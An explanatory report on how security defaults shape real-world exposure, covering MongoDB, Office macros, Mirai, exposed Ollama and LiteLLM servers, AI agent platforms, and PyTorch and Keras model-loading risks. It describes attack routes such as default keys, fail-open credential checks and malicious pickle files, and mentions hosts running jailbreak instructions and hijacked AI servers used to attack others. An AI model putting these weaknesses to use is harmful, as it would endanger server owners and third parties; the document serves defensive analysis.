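In November 2017 MongoDB went further by requiring whoever started the database, from version 3.6 on, to turn on network access explicitly. The Next Web's *MongoDB 3.6 comes hardened against database ransomware by default* (2017) predicted that open databases would stop being a problem, but in 2020 Sophos' *MongoDB ransom threats step up from blackmail to full-on wiping* reported ransom notes in close to 23,000 databases, about half of all those then exposed. These counts don't allow a fair before-and-after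 comparison, because they mix old and new versions and don't account for how many people used MongoDB. There is also no good evidence that the change pushed attackers elsewhere. They did attack other data stores, including Elasticsearch and Hadoop, but Trend Micro's *Hacking Groups Attack More than 20 Thousand MongoDB Databases* described those attacks before version 3.6 came out.

New storage areas in Amazon's storage service, S3, were private by default from the start, and the well-known leaks came from customers who had opened them. In April 2023 Amazon began adding a second default to new storage areas, a setting that blocks public access even if the owner later grants it by mistake. An owner who wants a public area now has to remove the block first. Amazon left existing storage areas as they were, so this change also spread only as customers created new ones.

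Microsoft's change to Office has clearer figures. Macros are small programs inside documents, and criminals had long emailed people documents containing harmful ones. Microsoft said in October 2021 that it would disable an older type of macro by default, and in February 2022 that it would block the main type, VBA, in files from the internet. It replaced the old prompt with a notice that the macros were blocked and a button to learn more. *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World*, by the security firm Proofpoint, reports that macro use in the criminal email campaigns the firm tracks fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Computer Weekly reports that campaigns using VBA macros fell from just under 70 a month to just over 21.

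However, the measured fall came before the new default was finally in place. Microsoft suspended the block at the beginning of July 2022 and recommitted to it on 20 July. A vice-president at Proofpoint thought attackers had "got the message that this is coming" and changed their methods early.

Attackers also turned to file types that can get around the macro block. Over the same months, campaigns using disk-image files rose by more than 150% and those using Windows shortcut files by 1,675%, according to Proofpoint figures published by Information Security Buzz. Wixey's *Are threat actors turning to archives and disk images* describes a similar shift in attacks detected by the security company Sophos. The percentages don't show how common such files were before, and none of these figures measure the number of victims. The new default, or the prospect of it, plainly made macros less attractive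 to criminals, but it's much less clear how many people it saved from infection.

Google's two-step login is the only case here with a figure for harm. Two-step login requires something besides a password, such as a tap on the user's phone. In 2021 Google began switching it on for people who hadn't asked for it. In *Making you safer with 2SV*, Kim (2022) reported that Google had done this for more than 150 million people and that compromised accounts among them had fallen by 50%.

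That wording suggests a comparison of the same accounts before and after. SC Magazine's *Google mandatory two-step verification cut compromises in half* instead describes enrolled accounts as half as likely to be compromised as unenrolled ones. HotHardware's *Google Claims Forcing 2FA On 150M User Accounts Led To 50 Percent* (2022) reports that Google enrolled only accounts with a suitable set-up. The difference between the two readings matters because the owners of those accounts may have been more careful anyway. Kim also gives no figures on whether attackers turned to accounts without two-step login.

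Most of those 150 million people were ordinary account holders, so the result is limited evidence about experts. It does help explain the weaker results for MongoDB, because Google could change existing accounts on its own servers, while a new MongoDB default reached only people who installed a new version.

### Mirai and the passwords that owners could not change

The Mirai botnet is a standard example of what happens when people keep factory passwords. In 2016, Mirai hijacked security cameras, video recorders and home routers to form a botnet, a network of devices that an attacker controls remotely. It looked for devices that accepted remote logins and tried ten username and password pairs chosen at random from a list of 62, many of them factory settings. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) estimates that it infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first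 20 hours and then levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000. In October 2016 it attacked Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and disrupted access to sites including Amazon, Netflix and PayPal.

Many owners couldn't change the default password. Flashpoint, a security firm, found that in some devices the password was built into the software, and the settings page had no record of the account. Changing the visible passwords did not change the hidden one, according to Krebs on Security (2018).

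Many of the recorders contained parts and software from a Chinese supplier, XiongMai, which other companies customised and sold under their own brands. Pen Test Partners' *What did Mirai miss?* explains that those companies could have set a new password when they did so, but blames XiongMai for telling them too little about how to do it. Technical staff at the manufacturers therefore kept the default, and their customers had to accept it. An integrator of an AI model can put its customers in the same position.

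Passwords explain only part of Mirai's growth. It peaked at about 600,000 devices at the end of November, after a new variant began breaking into routers through a software flaw, and it shrank after Deutsche Telekom repaired its customers' routers. Antonakakis and colleagues recommend random factory passwords but expect attackers to respond by looking for more such flaws, so they also want devices to refuse remote connections from the wider internet by default.

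Again, fixing the default in new software did little to protect old devices. DShield, which monitors attacks on the internet, warned one manufacturer about its recorders, and the manufacturer released an update that turned off remote login. Two years later, many recorders without such an update were still online.

### When skilled people override a default

People who know how to change a setting usually do so when it stops them from getting something done. The MongoDB owner with a website on another machine is one example, and Acar and colleagues' experiment provides another. The simple layer of cryptography.io covers encryption with a single shared key. For tasks that involve a public and a private key, programmers had to use a lower layer called "hazmat", for hazardous materials, where they make the choices themselves. On those tasks, the library lost nearly all of its security advantage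 over PyCrypto. The researchers suspect the lower layer was the reason.

A safe default therefore has to cover the product's ordinary uses, or skilled users will work around it just when they need its protection. The macro block has the same weakness in an office that depends on macros from outside.

Copied instructions are another common reason, and they can lead to secure or insecure code. Every student who stored passwords safely had copied the code. Among the freelancers, 16 had obviously copied their security code, and only seven of them had copied one of the two stronger methods. Acar and colleagues found that pasting code roughly tripled the odds of a working solution but had no noticeable effect on whether it was secure. People who copy code are looking for something that works, and its security depends on the example they copy.

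A security team ought to help because its members ask about security, and asking made the biggest difference in the password studies. When Naiakshina and colleagues went back to 18 freelancers who had stored passwords as plain text and asked for something secure, 12 switched to hashing. Half of the 18 sent a new version within about three hours. Software can also prompt developers to improve security. The same paper describes an experiment with 53 GitHub users in which 73% of those who saw a security warning with advice improved their insecure code.

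Having more at stake also seems to help. In Bonneau and Preibusch's survey of 150 websites, sites that held payment details generally handled passwords well, while the worst practices were on content sites that had little to lose from a breach. Sites that take payments are also more likely to employ security staff, so the survey can't separate the effect of having security staff from the effect of having more to lose.

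## What happens when AI servers and agents are run as shipped?

By default, early versions of MongoDB accepted connections from other machines and required no password. Programs that serve AI models have the same two settings, and a stranger can use a server only if both are permissive.

A server "listens" when it waits for requests at a network address. If that address is 127.0.0.1, other machines can't connect. If it listens on all of the computer's addresses, any machine that can reach the computer can send it requests. A home router usually blocks connections from outside. A rented server often has a public address, so any machine on the internet can reach it unless a firewall blocks the connection.

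A login checks who sent a request. People usually log in with a password, while programs send a key, a string of characters that the server checks. If a model server accepts outside connections and has no login, a stranger can typically run the model at the owner's expense. With some software, the stranger can also delete models or use tools the owner has connected.

### Fifteen programs, 320,102 public services

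Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, searched for public servers running any of 15 programs. Some of the programs run models and others provide a chat window. Two, Jupyter Notebook and FastAPI, are general programming tools that people also use for AI.

The researchers searched FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines, for signs of each program, such as its page title, usual port number or the text "Ollama is running". They checked some of the results by hand. By 20 April 2025 they had found 320,102 services.

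That total includes services that require a login, because their login pages are also public. Hou and colleagues sent requests without a password or key to a sample of each program's services to see how many would respond. They left out FastAPI and AnythingLLM, whose installations vary too much to compare.

| Program | Main use | Public services | Share of sample that answered |
|---|---|---|---|
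| Llamafile | Running models | 39 | 80.6% |
| Ollama | Running models | 155,423 | 80.5% |
| Gradio | Demonstration pages | 9,729 | 16.2% |
| Jupyter Notebook | Programming | 24,531 | 14.0% |
| ComfyUI | Generating images | 15,219 | 11.2% |
| llama.cpp | Running models | 4,234 | 10.2% |
| vLLM | Running models | 6,077 | 2.8% |
| Jan | Chat | 28,445 | 1.3% |
| Open WebUI | Chat | 37,242 | 0.5% |
| NextChat | Chat | 25,883 | 0.3% |

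The three programs missing from the table all had rates below 4%. If each program's rate held across all of its public services, about 133,000 would have answered, or 43% of the total for the 13 programs. Ollama servers make up about 94% of those 133,000 but only half of all the services, so much of the evidence that public AI servers lack logins comes from Ollama.

Among the sampled Ollama servers, 75% responded to a request for a list of models, 57% to a request for text and 28% at the address for deleting a model. But the researchers say they sent only harmless, read-only requests, so a response at the deletion address doesn't prove that a stranger could have deleted anything.

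A low rate also does not prove that a program has a login. Some services returned a "not found" error, which would be expected if the search results included a different program by mistake.

Duplicates are another problem. One domain had 6,206 services on two network addresses. Hou and colleagues think such domains come from automated copies of the same installation, often ComfyUI, Jan or vLLM. Decoys that imitate many programs at once could look similar. Either way, the low rates for those three programs may be a poor measure of how ordinary people run them.

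### Does Ollama ship exposed?

Hou and colleagues write that Ollama "exposes RESTful APIs publicly by default without authentication", meaning that anyone can send it requests. Hammouchi and Lenzini say it accepts requests only from the machine it runs on until the operator applies the documented multi-user setting, so the two claims can't both be true of the same installation.

Ollama's documentation supports Hammouchi and Lenzini, since it gives 127.0.0.1 as the default address. But *Probllama*, a June 2024 report by the cloud security company Wiz, explains that the standard Linux installation listened locally while the Docker version was open to the outside. The Docker command that Ollama supplies still opens the server in the way described earlier.

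Hou and colleagues' opening claim therefore holds for Docker installations on machines without a firewall. It does not hold for plain installations, although they are right that these also lack a login. Later in the paper, they give an account of the causes that fits the evidence better, in which developers assume that listening locally is safe enough and operators then unintentionally expose the software through containers or port forwarding.

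Requests from the internet can also reach Ollama by a route that a check of the preset would miss. Ollama's documentation gives commands for two tunnelling services, which provide a public web address for a program on a private computer. The server still listens only on 127.0.0.1, as shipped, but requests from the internet reach it through the tunnel. Neither command adds a login, and neither do the documentation's sample settings for Nginx, a program that can pass outside requests on to Ollama.

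No scan shows how many Ollama servers became public by each route, but ComfyUI provides limited evidence of how often operators expose servers themselves. About 41% of the ComfyUI servers that disclosed system details were public because someone had started the program with an option to listen on every address. Those operators had changed the default, though they may have copied the option from a guide.

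An Ollama server exposed to the internet has no login unless the operator has added one, however it came to be exposed. The default address accepts connections only from the same machine, so it protects only people who never need remote access to the model. A built-in login would also protect people who need remote access, including those who exposed the server by accident.

### Newer counts and the companies behind them

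Most of the newer counts come from companies that sell data about exposed servers or protection against them. These companies have the equipment and a reason to look, but they also benefit from high counts.

Censys sells data from its scans of the internet. eSecurity Planet's *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* reports that the company found more than 294,000 network addresses exposing one of 43 AI tools, up from about 183,000 in October 2025. The count includes tools that outsiders could reach, whether or not the tools required a login.

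Censys also worked with SentinelLABS, the research group of the security software company SentinelOne. The group's *Silent Brothers* describes 175,108 Ollama hosts seen over 293 days. Of these, 36% appeared only once. Another 13%, or about 23,000, appeared more than 100 times each and produced 76% of the observations.

The larger figure is a total over 293 days, not the number of servers open at any one time. More than half of the hosts were on the networks of fixed-line telecom companies, which include home broadband providers. Home connections often change address, so one computer could be counted several times. The 23,000 persistent hosts are closer to the 16,059 servers that Xu, Li and colleagues found on the last day of their year-long scan.

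*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Mysterium VPN, a company that sells private internet connections, found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints. Only 2% had an HTTP authentication gate, one common kind of login. Some of the remaining 98% may still have restricted access, because other software checks keys in its own way.

Intruder, which sells a service for finding exposed systems, reported in an article it contributed to The Hacker News that it had sent the word "Hello" to more than 5,200 Ollama servers that listed a connected model. The model answered on 31% of them, or roughly 1,600 servers. The other servers had still let an outsider see which models they held.

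Intruder's 31% is well below the 57% that Hou and colleagues reported for text requests, but the two groups found their servers differently. Intruder started from public records of the certificates that websites use for encryption, so its sample leaned towards operators who had set up an encrypted address and may have been more careful in other ways too. More than 40% of the services Hou and colleagues studied used unencrypted connections, where someone along the route could read a key as it passed.

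Of the models Intruder identified, 518 passed requests on to commercial models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. If a stranger uses one of the 518, its owner may have to pay the commercial provider's usage fees as well as the electricity bill.

All of these figures may include decoy servers, or honeypots, which researchers put online to attract attackers and record what they try. Hammouchi and Lenzini built one that imitates Ollama and a dozen or so other AI services without running a model. It replies with prepared text, varying small details so that repeated answers don't look identical. A scan that looks for a page title or a list of models, or that sends "Hello", could easily count it as real. A question with a checkable answer would expose it, because it can't work out the answer.

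The choice of search engine can matter even more. In *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, insecurestack repeated a search for Ollama servers on Shodan, a competitor of FOFA. Cisco's security researchers had found 1,139 in September 2025, and the repeat found more than 25,000 in April 2026. The author thinks better indexing explains only part of the rise.

However, Hou and colleagues had found 155,423 Ollama servers on FOFA in April 2025, five months before the search that returned 1,139. A gap that large can't come from people switching servers on and off. Any claim about growth is therefore doubtful unless the counts come from the same search engine and that engine hasn't changed.

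### LiteLLM and the example key

Ollama has no login, but LiteLLM does, so LiteLLM can be used to study whether operators would replace an unsafe one. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway, a program that companies put between their own applications and the AI models they pay for. It stores the company's keys for each model provider and has access to every request and reply.

The operator of a LiteLLM gateway is supposed to choose a master key, which works as the administrator's password. The setup guide uses "sk-1234" as an example, and a comment below it tells operators to choose a long, random key before they rely on the gateway. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that Wiz tried the example key on 3,074 public gateways and that 9.6% either accepted it or required no login. *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (The Hacker News, 2026) dates the scan to February and gives the breakdown behind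 this table.

| State of the gateway | Number | Share of all 3,074 |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the example key | 2,780 | 90.4% |
| Had no key set, so accepted anything | 191 | 6.2% |
| Still used the example key | 103 | 3.4% |

Nearly one in ten public gateways were open, and these had one of two defaults. About 65% of the 294 open gateways had no master key, and 35% had the example key from the guide, so only about one in 30 public gateways used that key.

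About 90% of the gateways tested rejected the example key, "sk-1234", which counts against the idea that operators keep whatever defaults they receive. These operators had good reasons to change the key, since the guide told them to and a stranger could use it to run up their bills. Some may still have chosen a weak key. The scan also could not reach gateways on private networks, where operators may have felt less need to change the example key.

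Roughly 10% of LiteLLM gateways gave strangers access, while about 80% of the sampled Ollama servers answered strangers' requests. The tests differed, but the gap is large. LiteLLM's users are probably more often companies with something to protect, so the built-in login can't explain the whole gap. But it does give operators a setting to restrict access, and the guide points it out.

Until version 1.82.0-stable, the gateway required a login only if a master key was set, so a gateway started without one gave every visitor full administrator rights. An administrator could read the stored provider keys and, in Wiz's tests, could also obtain the credentials that the gateway's machine used with its cloud provider. The Hacker News found no report of anyone doing this to a real gateway.

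The newer version no longer makes every visitor an administrator when no key is set, though gateways that haven't been updated still do. Anyone using the example key can replace it without updating the gateway. On 9 September 2026, the day Wiz published its findings, the guide still contained the example key, "sk-1234".

LiteLLM's security policy classes attacks that depend on a setup mistake, such as not setting a master key, as "explicitly not in ...". Some limit on scope is necessary because the maintainers can't fix every operator's configuration. But they could reduce the damage from a missing key by changing their own code, and they did.

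The same issue explains why LiteLLM and Wiz disagreed about the severity of a second flaw, which let an administrator run code on the gateway. LiteLLM rated it 2.1 out of 10 because an attacker would first need a highly privileged account. Wiz stressed that the code ran with the fullest rights inside the gateway's container. Both descriptions are accurate, but the low rating depends on someone having changed the default, because every visitor to an older gateway with no key already had the privileged account.

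No good figure exists for how many gateways are open now. Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026) says nearly one in ten "still accepts" the default key, but that figure was seven months old when the article appeared. Wiz scanned again in August and found more than 85,000 apparent gateways, 28 times as many as in February. Wiz thinks most were decoys or test systems, so the two counts aren't comparable.

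### Agents that can act

A stranger who reaches an ordinary model server gets text from it. An agent can also change files, send messages or run programs, so its defaults determine what an intruder or a mistaken model can do.

The most visible of these defaults is whether an agent asks for approval before it runs a command. As the laptop example showed, OpenCode runs most commands without asking, while Zed's agent was set to ask. A request for approval can stop an agent's mistake if the operator reads it. It helps much less when the agent's control page is open to the internet, because the stranger giving the instructions may also be the one approving the commands.

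Intruder found more than 90 exposed installations of this kind, in sectors including government and finance. Some ran Flowise or n8n, which are platforms for building and managing agents. Visitors could read and change the agents' instructions. One Flowise installation hid its stored passwords, which limited the immediate damage, but visitors could still get much of the same information through the tools those passwords unlocked.

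SentinelLABS reports that 48% of the Ollama hosts it saw advertised "tool calling", which means that a model on the server can generate requests to use tools. It treats this as a sign that the hosts can run code and reach other systems, which somewhat overstates the danger. With Ollama, the program querying the model normally carries out those requests, so a stranger who connects directly to the server doesn't automatically get access to the owner's tools. The risk is much higher with a gateway or agent platform that runs the tools itself.

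LiteLLM is such a gateway. It connects models to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for doing so. An operator can make a tool available to every user with one setting, and LiteLLM's documentation recommends this for low-risk tools such as calendars and internal knowledge bases. That may be sensible if every user is an employee, but for a time the gateway couldn't distinguish employees from strangers, which made the setting a poor choice.

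The problem arose because the software "failed open", meaning that it allowed actions it couldn't verify instead of blocking them, which is called "failing closed". LiteLLM's MCP connection accepted both the gateway's own keys and credentials for outside services such as GitHub. When it didn't recognise a credential, it treated the credential as one for an outside service and let the request through.

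According to Shriki, Wiz confirmed the flaw on hundreds of public gateways. LiteLLM has since fixed it, and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, lists it among flaws that attackers have used. A strong master key did not protect against it, so operators who had followed the guide were exposed too. Unlike the missing key, the flaw was a programming error, and no operator could have found it in the settings. Usually only the maintainer can decide whether the software grants or refuses access when a check fails.

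OpenCode's fallback of asking for permission would fail closed, but the shipped policy described earlier never lets it apply.

Isolation limits the damage when approval and login fail. A program in a container sees only the files the operator has given it, which is one reason people install AI tools with Docker. But containers differ in what they allow. Wiz found that the Docker version of Ollama ran with full administrator rights inside its container, which made the flaw Wiz was reporting easier to exploit. LiteLLM's container could still send requests over the network, which Wiz used to reach the cloud credentials. Judging an agent's isolation therefore requires knowing what the agent can still reach, including over the network.

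Hammouchi and Lenzini expected people to attack their decoy, so they had the operating system block connections from it to other machines. That way, the decoy couldn't be used to attack others even if their own code had a bug. Few agents could work under this rule, because most need the network to be useful. An operator could still limit an agent to a short list of destinations, but would have to know what the agent needs.

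OpenClaw shows how these choices interact on a personal machine. Under its earlier name, ClawdBot, it averaged 2.6 newly catalogued security flaws a day, according to Intruder. The rate is alarming, but a popular program with public code attracts many people looking for flaws, and the count doesn't measure how many users were harmed.

Hammouchi and Lenzini's decoy also imitates OpenClaw. Among other things, it monitors for attempts to gain administrator access without a login and for requests that exploit "localhost trust", the practice of accepting a request because it seems to come from the same computer. This is reasonable on a laptop, where such requests normally come from the owner's own programs.

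The assumption can fail when the owner wants to use the agent from elsewhere. If they install a program on the same machine to forward outside requests, those requests can appear to be local. Docker's usual network setup causes a related problem by replacing each visitor's address with an internal one, which Hammouchi and Lenzini had to work around. Software that uses addresses to establish trust may then check the wrong one. The default then no longer protects the owner, even though they haven't switched off any protection.

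### Safe installations and unseen harm

A scan can count public servers, but it can't show what share of all installations they represent. The 155,423 Ollama servers that Hou and colleagues found would have been about 16% of all installations if there were a million in April 2025, and under 2% if there were ten million. Wiz mentioned hundreds of thousands of monthly downloads of the Docker version in 2024, but that doesn't give the number of installations, because one person may download it many times and automated systems do so constantly.

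The missing total matters for judging defaults because scans can't find servers that a default has kept private. Someone who installs Ollama on a laptop and changes nothing isn't in any of this section's counts. Scans therefore make the preset address look less effective than it is. They are better evidence about the lack of a login, which matters only once a server is public.

Some owners may also make their servers public on purpose, to share them. Hou and colleagues mention websites that list openly available Ollama servers. SentinelLABS found at least 201 hosts using standard instructions that tell a model to ignore its safety restrictions. Their operators did this deliberately, so a safer default would probably not have changed their minds.

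It can be hard to contact a server's owner. SentinelLABS could not classify the networks behind 16% to 19% of its observations, depending on the method. If a server belongs to a cloud company's customer, the company can pass on a warning. Amazon hosted 88,257 of the services that Hou and colleagues found. For a computer on a home connection, there may be no one who has both the owner's contact details and the authority to use them.

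Evidence of attacks comes mostly from decoys. *Proof Over Prediction*, from Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, reports nearly 10,000 attack attempts on the company's decoys. These included use of a serious LiteLLM flaw within five days of the flaw's publication. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes sustained attacks tailored to the inner workings of each program. In Hammouchi and Lenzini's first deployment, a program built to steal cloud credentials arrived from three sources.

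These results leave little doubt that attackers look for exposed AI servers and reach them quickly. But decoys look vulnerable by design and have no business to disrupt, so the results can't show how often attacks on real servers succeed or how much they harm the owners.

Some of the harm may also fall on people who never installed anything. Zenity says attackers have taken over exposed AI servers, without the owners' knowledge, to run agents that attack other organisations. Here one person's accident enables another's deliberate misuse, linking two kinds of harm that a discussion of defaults otherwise has to separate. A safer default would have kept the attacker from using that server, although they could look for another or rent one.

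Neither victim is likely to trace the damage to a setting. The organisation under attack sees traffic from an unfamiliar address and has no reason to suspect that it comes from a model server. The server's owner may notice only a slow machine or a higher bill. According to Intruder, Ollama doesn't store the messages it handles. Even an owner who logs requests may find the same internal address on every entry if the server runs under Docker's usual network setup.

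## What does it take to switch an AI tool to a safer default?

If Ollama started requiring a login, every program that connects to it without one would stop working until somebody updated it. Switching to a safer default often breaks existing programs in this way. The maintainers of PyTorch, an open-source library that many developers use to build and run models, made such a switch in January 2025 because some model files can run code on the computer that opens them.

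### Why a model file can run code

A model's weights are only numbers, and a file of numbers can't do anything by itself. But developers often want to save more than the weights, such as the model's structure or the state of an unfinished training run. Most work in the programming language Python, whose built-in pickle format can store almost any object a program is using.

A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding an object. Python carries out these instructions when a program opens the file, and they can include fetching and running a function from software on the computer. In an ordinary file, this rebuilds the model. An attacker can write a file that instead runs a harmful function, with whatever access the person opening it has. The function runs while the file loads, so the attack works even if the victim never uses the model.

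Python's documentation warns that pickle "is not secure". The security firm Trail of Bits' *Never a dill moment* (2021) quotes that warning and explains that programs can restrict what a pickle file may run. None of the machine-learning libraries the firm inspected did so, and the firm thought attackers could almost always get around such restrictions.

Opening a malicious file with the usual settings counts as an accident, so a safer default could help.

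### PyTorch's slow change

PyTorch saves files with pickle and opens them with the function torch.load. In 2022, PyTorch's *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load` (#86812)* added a restricted mode that rebuilds arrays of numbers and a few basic Python types, and rejects most other things. PyTorch left the option off by default.

PyTorch (2022) added the weights_only option to torch.load in version 1.13, released on 28 October 2022. For the next 21 months, programmers got the protection only if they knew to turn it on. Starting with version 2.4, released on 24 July 2024, torch.load displayed a warning if the programmer hadn't chosen a setting (PyTorch, 2024). The warning text, in PyTorch's *Add warning for weights_only (#129239)*, explains that a malicious file could run code and that the default would change in a future release.

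PyTorch (2025) switched the default in version 2.6, released on 29 January 2025, and acknowledged that the change would break compatibility with existing programs. By then, the option had been available to programmers for 27 months, and the warning had been in place for six months.

In *BC-Breaking Change*, PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki pointed to a recent attack in which a ByteDance intern reportedly put harmful code into saved models to disrupt a large training operation. The intern's colleagues would have had little reason to distrust those files, so the usual advice to open only files from trusted sources would not have helped them much.

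Some developers used the warning period to prepare. In September 2024, njzjz (2024) found that the restricted mode rejected a number in a project's saved models because it was in the format of NumPy, a Python library for arithmetic. The project first changed how it saved files and left the stricter loading for later. Lightning AI, which makes a training library built on PyTorch, set its automated tests to ignore the warning but let PyTorch's default apply when people loaded models through its software.

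The warning also reached people who could do little about it. In *About Whisper open source and "weights_only=False"*, a user on OpenAI's forum worried about seeing it every time they installed Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model. The code that triggered the warning was in Whisper, so a lasting fix had to come from OpenAI.

### What broke, and how people restored the old behaviour

PyTorch recommends saving only a model's weights, as a "state dict", and files saved this way generally loaded as before. Files that contained a whole model stopped loading, as did many that contained NumPy arrays or other objects the restricted mode didn't allow.

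PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* describes the error message that appears, which gives two ways to open the file. The programmer can set weights_only to False, which will probably work but lets the file run code, or keep the restricted mode and add the items the file needs to a list of permitted ones. PyTorch advises doing either only if the programmer trusts the source.

Setting weights_only to False takes one small edit, while finding everything to permit if it stays True can take several attempts, so a busy maintainer would choose the edit. vviitani-amd proposed it for fairseq, a toolkit for language and speech models, so that its code would work as before. ahmetozer27 proposed the same change in *Fix torch checkpoint loading* for Bark, which generates speech and other audio.

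An integrator can undo a safer default without the operator noticing. If a library's maintainers hard-code the setting to False, everyone who uses the library gets the old behaviour, even with the newest version of PyTorch. The maintainers may know that their own model file is harmless, but the same line of code may also open files from strangers.

PyTorch gives operators a partial remedy for libraries that are too permissive. One setting on the operator's machine forces the restricted mode everywhere, even where a library's code selects the old behaviour. Another restores the old behaviour, but only where the code leaves the choice open, so it cannot override a library that explicitly selects the restricted mode.

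The new default reached only people who installed version 2.6 or later, the same limit that weakened MongoDB's change. Code that has to work with older versions must still turn on the restricted mode explicitly. In April 2026, about 15 months after the default changed, onnxruntime's *Use weights_only for torch.load checkpoints (#28097)* added that setting to two scripts in Microsoft's software for running models.

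The restricted mode was itself flawed. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, reports that in versions up to 2.5.1 a malicious file could run code even with weights_only switched on. Version 2.6 fixed this, but people who had relied on the setting in older versions had less protection than they thought. The person who found the flaw says in GitHub's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025) that people had chosen the setting precisely because they knew the alternative was unsafe.

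A second flaw lasted longer, until version 2.10. It let a malicious file corrupt the computer's memory in restricted mode and potentially run code, according to *CVE-2026-24747 Detail* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. Version 2.6 therefore has the safer default but also a known way around it. Even so, an attacker now has to exploit a bug in the loader, whereas before they only had to use pickle as designed.

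### Files without instructions

The safetensors format avoids the problem by storing weights without any instructions to run. It also lets a program read weights from disk as it needs them, which gives developers a reason besides security to use it. In version 2.13, PyTorch (2026) made torch.load recognise safetensors files automatically. Before that, programmers needed a separate library.

PyTorch calls the safetensors format widely adopted, but *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) describes low adoption of safer alternatives such as safetensors. Neither source gives a percentage. They may be describing different groups of developers, since PyTorch names large distributors such as Hugging Face and Stability AI, while the study examined models that come with their own code.

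PyTorch changed its default for saving files less than its default for loading them. In version 2.6, torch.save still used pickle by default. A developer who kept both defaults would keep producing pickle files, though most of those containing only weights would open in restricted mode.

### Models that need their own code

A model's weights need code to run them. For common designs, that code is already part of Transformers, Hugging Face's library for downloading and running models. A model with a new design may need extra Python files, which its developer uploads alongside the weights. Siddiq and colleagues give DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, as an example.

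Transformers runs these files if the user sets trust_remote_code to True. The files can then do anything on the computer that the user's other Python programs can do. Safetensors doesn't prevent this, because the code is in a separate file from the weights.

Siddiq and colleagues counted how many models come with such code on five hubs.

| Hub | Share with custom code | Models with custom code | All models |
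|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 1.7% | 36,697 | 2,107,935 |
| OpenCSG | 3.2% | 6,165 | 192,556 |
| ModelScope | 4.6% | 3,193 | 68,736 |
| PyTorch Hub | 100% | 26 | 26 |
| OpenMMLab | 100% | 16 | 16 |

The five hubs together have 46,097 models with custom code, but that figure probably includes duplicates. OpenCSG gained 3,863 of its 6,165 in August 2024, which the researchers link to a new feature for copying models from other sites. They also counted any model whose files had certain names, so some may load without the extra code. But the count doesn't measure how much the models are used, and one popular model can matter more than thousands that nobody downloads.

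Automated checks on the code found a lot of careless programming but no clear evidence of malware. One tool, Bandit, flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face models with custom code, and about 78% of those findings concerned a single low-severity coding habit. Searches for known malware mostly matched harmless signs such as unusual file types. These checks can miss a well-hidden attack, and code that is harmless today can change if someone takes over its developer's account.

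Siddiq and colleagues also read just over 600 online discussions about trust_remote_code and a similar setting in PyTorch Hub. Many developers thought trust_remote_code only let the library read descriptive information about a model. Others confused it with the setting that specifies which version of a model to download. Someone with either belief can switch off the protection without knowingly accepting the risk, although the setting's name does mention both trust and code.

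Other developers asked the maintainers of Transformers to add the code for particular models to the library. Users could then run those models without changing the default, and the maintainers could review the code. That would mean more work for the maintainers, and a new design would still need the setting until they had added its code.

### Five frameworks, five hubs and six new flaws

Other libraries share PyTorch's problem. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compared five frameworks, the libraries people use to build models. All five offered a safer way to load a model, but each safer method had a drawback.

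| Framework | Safer way to load a model | What the user gives up or has to do |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Weights only | Supply the model's code separately |
| TensorFlow | Training checkpoints | Supply the model's code separately |
| Keras | Safe mode, on by default | Do without some custom Python code |
| scikit-learn | Skops format | Review any items the library doesn't trust |
| scikit-learn | ONNX format | Accept a limited set of operations, with little scope for further training |
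| XGBoost | JSON format | Re-enter some training settings |

Supplying a model's code separately from its weights can just move the risk, because a user who loads only the weights may still copy the code from a stranger's web page and run it.

Of the five hubs, only Hugging Face documented automatic checks of uploaded files. Kaggle, TensorFlow Hub, Keras Hub and PyTorch Hub documented none, though Kaggle isolates its online notebooks.

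Digregorio and colleagues then looked for flaws in Keras's safe mode and in Skops, because both are presented as secure and let people share a complete model. They found three flaws in each, all of which allowed a malicious file to run code. Nobody had registered a flaw in Keras's safe mode before, seemingly because few people had looked for one.

Keras and Skops both describe a model in JSON, a plain text format for data, and use that description to decide which Python functions to run. Safety therefore depends on how strictly they check the description, although people tend to regard JSON as safe because it contains no code. Google's security team, which handled the Keras reports, told the researchers that "models are code" and that a truly safe mode wasn't really possible in Python.

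Two of the flaws were silent fallbacks. One part of Skops switched to an unsafe loader without warning the user if a file wasn't in the Skops format. Keras ignored its safe mode for model files in its older HDF5 format, so a user could write "safe_mode=True", load an HDF5 file and get no protection and no error. The documentation did say that the setting applied only to the newer format.

In the terms used for LiteLLM, both programs failed open. PyTorch's restricted mode normally fails closed, stopping with an error when it encounters something it doesn't recognise. This is more annoying for users, but they find out that something is wrong.

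When the researchers reported the HDF5 problem, Google's security team declined to fix it. The team said it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary", meaning a barrier that users should be able to rely on to stop an attacker. It conceded that the name might be poor and said it didn't speak for the Keras developers. The researchers then went to the Keras developers, who extended safe mode to old files in version 3.11.3.

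The fix improved safe mode but didn't make clear what protection users could expect from it. Google's security team had advised people not to rely on it, while the Keras developers kept repairing it under the same name. A user who had seen only the name would reasonably assume that someone vouched for the feature.

The researchers also uploaded attack files for all six flaws to Hugging Face, with its permission, to test the hub's scanners. Three were labelled "Unsafe", and one scan never finished. The other two were Skops files, which none of the scanners supported, yet Hugging Face labelled them "Safe", giving users false reassurance. It also labelled two harmless Keras models "Unsafe" because they contained a type of custom layer that attackers can abuse. Such false alarms lead people to ignore warnings.

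### How a setting's name changes people's confidence

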